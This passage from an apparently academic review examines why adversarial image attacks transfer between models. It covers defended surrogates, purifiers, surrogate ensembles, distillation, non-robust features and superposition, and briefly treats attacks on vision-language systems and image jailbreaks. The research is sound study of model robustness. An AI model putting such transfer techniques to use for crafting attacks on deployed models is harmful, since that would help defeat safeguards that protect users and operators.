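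Fenaux and colleagues used measured error rates as the outcomes of a game. The defender chooses between an ordinary and a defended target, and the attacker chooses between an ordinary and a defended surrogate without knowing the defender's choice. The target's average error rates under the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet were as follows.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
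| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always used a defended target, the attacker would use a defended surrogate and cause an error rate of 36.41%. The defender does slightly better by using an ordinary target 21.5% of the time, which makes the attacker's two options equally good:

$$0.215\times58.16+0.785\times30.01\;\approx\;0.215\times34.84+0.785\times36.41\;\approx\;36.07 .$$

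Fenaux and colleagues treat the difference of 0.34 points as the defender's loss from disclosing whether a model has a defence. They found such a loss in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and it never exceeded 1.04 points. It arises because their model makes a defender who discloses this commit to one type of target. A defender who published the probabilities, but not the outcome of each draw, would lose nothing, because in a zero-sum game the best mix is equally good when the opponent knows it.

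## The observations a theory of transfer has to explain

A surrogate can be a poor classifier and still produce attacks that transfer. Early evidence came from the 2016 attack on hosted models, whose substitute networks started from very few images. In *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), four of the surrogates got more than a third of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, yet attacks built on them worked better than attacks built on standard versions of the same networks.

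### Defended surrogates

The four inaccurate surrogates were adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues attacked 2,000 photographs with a max-norm limit of 16/255 and tested the altered images on eight defended and eight ordinary targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Accuracy of defended targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
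|---|---|---|
| Defended | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Defended surrogates did better against both defended and undefended targets. The defended targets classified only about 59% to 69% of photographs correctly before any attack, so this doesn't show that they are easier to fool with defended surrogates.

The defence was also mild. Awad and colleagues had trained the networks against changes of up to 2/255, and a direct attack of 5/255 cut the four surrogates' accuracy to between 3.8% and 8.1%. The experiment used changes of 16/255, so it measures how these networks fail well outside the range they were trained for. It therefore adds to the earlier evidence that mildly robust surrogates work well, but doesn't show whether strongly defended ones do.

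### Defences that fail together

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a perturbation limit of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, because a change that spoils the image will fool many models even if they share no weakness. They lowered the limit to 4/255 and used 500 photographs that every classifier in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack. Projected gradient descent then had these success rates:

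| Surrogate | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three other ordinary networks | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Defended ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6% |
| Four defended networks | One another | 1.4% to 13.6%, average 5.8% |

Sharing an architecture did not help attacks transfer when only one of the two networks had a defence. Between defended networks, transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, but even direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Transferred attacks kept between 10% and 32% of the direct success rate. Some of them may have succeeded on photographs that the network would have misclassified after any disturbance, which only a random-noise control could show.

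The pattern was clearer for three defended vision networks, each paired with the same language model to answer questions about images. Attacks built on CLIP, an ordinary vision network, succeeded against the defended systems at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks built on one defended system succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, which was 43% to 91% of the success rate of attacks built directly on the target.

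The highest figures in the study come from purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier labels it. An attack built through one purifier succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time against eight others, compared with 5.0% to 32.8% for an attack that ignored purifiers. But every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker already had most of the target. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. When they used a simple blur as the surrogate purifier, success against three of the stronger purifiers fell below 10%. This is good evidence that the purifier matters, but it does not show how often attacks would transfer between companies with different classifiers.

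### More surrogates, and students trained on them

Attacking several surrogates at once usually helps, as Yao and colleagues found, but the gain can be small when a single surrogate already works well. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) attacked a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 93% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 91% with a DenseNet-161 and 96% with both.

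The linear formula for gradient alignment suggests why the returns diminish. Suppose every pair among the surrogates and the target has the same alignment $r$, and the attacker follows the average of $K$ surrogate gradients, each scaled to length 1. The average then has an alignment with the target of

$$\frac{r\sqrt K}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)\,r}} .$$

With $r=0.1$, this gives 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.13 for two and 0.22 for eight, and it never exceeds $\sqrt r\approx0.32$ however many are added. If $r$ is zero, extra surrogates do not help. That would fit the 2024 image jailbreaks that worked only on the models they were built on, although nobody has shown that zero alignment was the reason.

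Pradhan and colleagues also trained a small ResNet-18 to imitate the output probabilities of the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-161, a method called distillation. Attacks built on this student succeeded 95% of the time and took 33 seconds for 10,000 images, compared with 200 seconds for attacks on both teachers. The student's attacks transferred less well when the teachers' probabilities were spread more evenly across the labels.

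This is weak evidence that distillation itself improves transfer. The experiment had one target, and the researchers reported the students whose attacks transferred best. The comparison does not appear to include a ResNet-18 trained without teachers, which might have done just as well. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 on a 0–255 scale, while a max-norm limit of 16/255 would allow at most 16.

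### Fragile features in the data

The best-known explanation for transfer is that separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns non-robust features. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

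$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0 .$$

The feature normally indicates the correct label, but an attacker can reverse it within the budget. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of +0.01 in every gibbon photograph and −0.01 in every panda photograph, while an outline has strengths of +0.5 and −0.5. Either feature identifies the animal perfectly. If the attacker can change each strength by 0.02, the texture's strength in a gibbon photograph can fall from +0.01 to −0.01, so it now indicates a panda, while the outline's can fall only from +0.5 to +0.48.

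Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the outline over the texture. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably both learn the texture, and an attack that reverses the texture will then fool both.

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs that looked mislabelled:

1. They gave each CIFAR-10 training photograph a new label, for example "deer" for a cat.
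2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "deer".
3. They trained a new network on the altered photographs with the new labels.
4. They tested this network on unaltered photographs, using the correct labels.

When the new labels were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When each class was given one fixed wrong label, it classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and ordinary training scored 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, random relabelling scored 87.9% and fixed relabelling 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

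The version with fixed labels is the stronger test. A network that had learned to recognise the visible animals would label a clean cat "deer" and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also identifies real deer. The version with random labels is easier to explain away, because a perturbation towards "deer" may add a faint trace of a robust feature. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy.

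To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues built a fixed-label training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. For architectures that scored higher on clean photographs after this training, attacks built on the ResNet-50 also succeeded more often against their ordinarily trained versions. We would expect this if both results depend on learning the same features as the ResNet-50, though five architectures and one surrogate make a small sample.

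### Attacks that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples work without any such feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that a ResNet18 would misclassify but ten other ResNet18s would not. The ten differed from the first only in their random starting weights. With $f$ for the first network, $f_i$ for the others and $t$ for the wrong label, his attack minimises

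$$L(f,\,x',\,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x',\,y) .$$

The first term pushes the first network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten correct. He then trained a fresh ResNet18 that the attack had not used, and repeated the mislabelling experiment. These are his results with a max-norm limit of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
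| Targeted success on a fresh network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after that training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's attacks mostly learned the visible animals and so gave the shifted labels. In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a feature. They add that the new training set fits the trend they had found across the five architectures, in which attacks that a network learns little from also transfer little.

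That reply is persuasive about transfer. Nakkiran refuted the idea that all adversarial examples are features, but his results support the link between features and transfer. They also show how much the mislabelling result depends on the attack. Even with ordinary attacks, his network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, but the reverse was true under an $L_2$ limit.

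His objection to the definition is harder to answer. He points out that for any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real data and changes abruptly elsewhere. Every data set therefore has non-robust features by the formal definition, just as any accurate classifier has edited copies that respond to an attack in the opposite way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than the idea of a feature their experiments support. Saying that two models share a non-robust feature therefore means little until someone specifies which features training finds.

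### Interference inside the network

A newer account looks for the weakness in how a network stores features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features' directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so turning one up also turns others up or down slightly. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, a network that reads off feature $j$ gets

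$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j) .$$

The sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But if an attacker raises 100 features by 0.05 each, and each overlaps the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, "gibbon" rises by 0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this link between interference and adversarial examples and noted that it could arguably predict transfer, but left open how much it matters in practice.

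Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition is linked to adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 networks, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they measured indirectly. They also suggest that the perturbations in the mislabelling experiment contain interfering mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. The clean accuracy alone cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on fragile patterns in the photographs.

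Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy networks received evidence for several classes, passed it through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and picked the class with the most evidence. The researchers varied only which classes tended to have evidence at the same time, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each pattern.

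| Evidence for different classes | Directions the networks learned | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Different in each network | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Linked in a ring | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, so the data alone did not create the weakness.

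Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two such networks have the same best attacks if a rotation turns one's directions into the other's. As in the proof by Gupta and colleagues, the rotation cancels out, so the two networks compute the same function. The overlaps between directions are roughly the slopes of the class scores, so matching overlaps are nearly equivalent to matching gradients. Gradient alignment alone doesn't explain why the gradients match. Stevinson and colleagues' explanation is that the data force different networks into the same arrangement.

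The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes in the last layer predicted how an attack disturbed classes other than the original and the intended one. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified 58.7% of images correctly, and the ten-dimensional version 89.3%. The arrangement of classes was very similar from one random start to the next, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. If a similar arrangement were enough for transfer, attacks between identically trained image networks should nearly always succeed, but Nakkiran's ordinary attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time and his special ones 0.8%. This suggests that the earlier layers matter too, at least in ResNets.

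Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and expect other causes to dominate in some networks.

### What the feature account predicts and what it merely fits

The idea of shared fragile features makes predictions that could have failed. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such features, so attacks built on an ordinary network should do badly against a network trained this way, and they do. Attacks also failed to transfer on the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where the two models relied on different features. Nakkiran's attacks fitted the trend that Ilyas and colleagues had found earlier.

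The success of defended surrogates is hard to explain if attacks transfer because networks share fragile features. Defended surrogates use fewer of these features, so their attacks should transfer less well. Awad and colleagues found that they transfer better, and suggest that these attacks disrupt meaningful features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which most networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) may reconcile the two explanations, since it argues that non-robust features are related to robust ones and uses the relationship to build targeted attacks that transfer. But if shared robust features can also cause transfer, the combined explanation fits good transfer from either kind of surrogate and is much less useful for predicting which will do better.

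The account predicts that ensembles improve transfer, but not by how much, because the target is more likely to use a feature that several surrogates use. It does not explain why an inaccurate surrogate would learn enough of the right features for attacks to transfer, although it does not rule this out.

Inferring shared features from a successful transfer and then using them to explain that transfer is circular. The mislabelling experiment avoids this circularity because its score comes from unaltered photographs and doesn't require trying the attacks on the target. But the experiment takes a lot of work, since it requires altering a whole training set and training a network with the target's architecture. It also gives only one score per architecture, so an attacker couldn't use it to predict whether a particular altered photograph will work.

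### What an adequate theory would have to do

A theory of transfer should predict failures as well as successes. Nakkiran's two attacks are a hard case because they used the same attacked network, fresh network and budget. A theory based only on how similar two models are would have to predict the same result for both attacks. A theory should also account for cases where transfer is stronger in one direction than the other, where targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones, and where image jailbreaks fail on closely related vision-language models.

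A theory of transfer has to use quantities that the person who needs the forecast can measure before the attack. A defender can measure the target's gradients or the overlaps in its last layer, but an attacker usually cannot. The sensitivity maps that Wang and colleagues use to compare defences have the same limitation, because drawing one requires the defence's gradients or its cleaned images.

The forecasts also need to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Similar models share more attacks" rules out very little, whereas a forecast of 30% to 40% success for a named surrogate and target could turn out to be false. The forecasts should be compared with those of Levy and colleagues' simple ranking method, which needs no theory of why attacks transfer. A new theory might explain more than this method, but an attacker would have no practical reason to prefer it unless it also predicted better.

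Finally, a theory must distinguish a shared cause from a coincidence, which requires an intervention. Stevinson and colleagues intervened by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. A comparable test of transfer would remove the suspected weakness from the target only. Attacks that relied on it should then fail on the target but still work on the surrogate, while unrelated attacks should succeed as often as before.

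In the table below, "predicts" means the result follows from the account, and "fits" means the account allows the result but would also have allowed the opposite. The table omits distillation because there is too little evidence to test anything.

| | Similar gradients | Manifold model | Discrepancy bounds | Shared fragile features | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate surrogates can work | Fits | Predicts, if the geometric parts match | Fits | Fits | Fits |
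| Ordinary surrogates do badly against defended targets | Predicts, through smaller gradients | Fits | Fits | Predicts | Predicts, through less interference |
| Mildly defended surrogates do better against ordinary targets | Fits, if smoothness counts too | Fits | Fits | Conflicts, unless robust features count too | Fits |
| Defended systems fail together | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| More surrogates help, with diminishing returns | Predicts | No prediction | Fits | Predicts only the direction | No prediction |
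| Two attacks on one network transfer at 52.1% and 0.8% | Fits, given the target's gradients | Conflicts, if the geometric parts match | Fits | Predicts, from what the attacks teach | No prediction |
| Predicts failures as well as successes | For small steps | Only where direct attacks fail too | No | For some groups of attacks | In toy networks |
| Measurable before the attack | With the target's gradients | No known method | With the target models | With the target's architecture and a new training run | With the target's weights |
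| Useful numbers for real models | Correlations only | No | No | A trend across five architectures | Numbers for toy networks only |
| Separates a shared cause from coincidence | No | Assumes a shared cause | No | Partly, through the mislabelling test | Partly, through interventions on toy networks |
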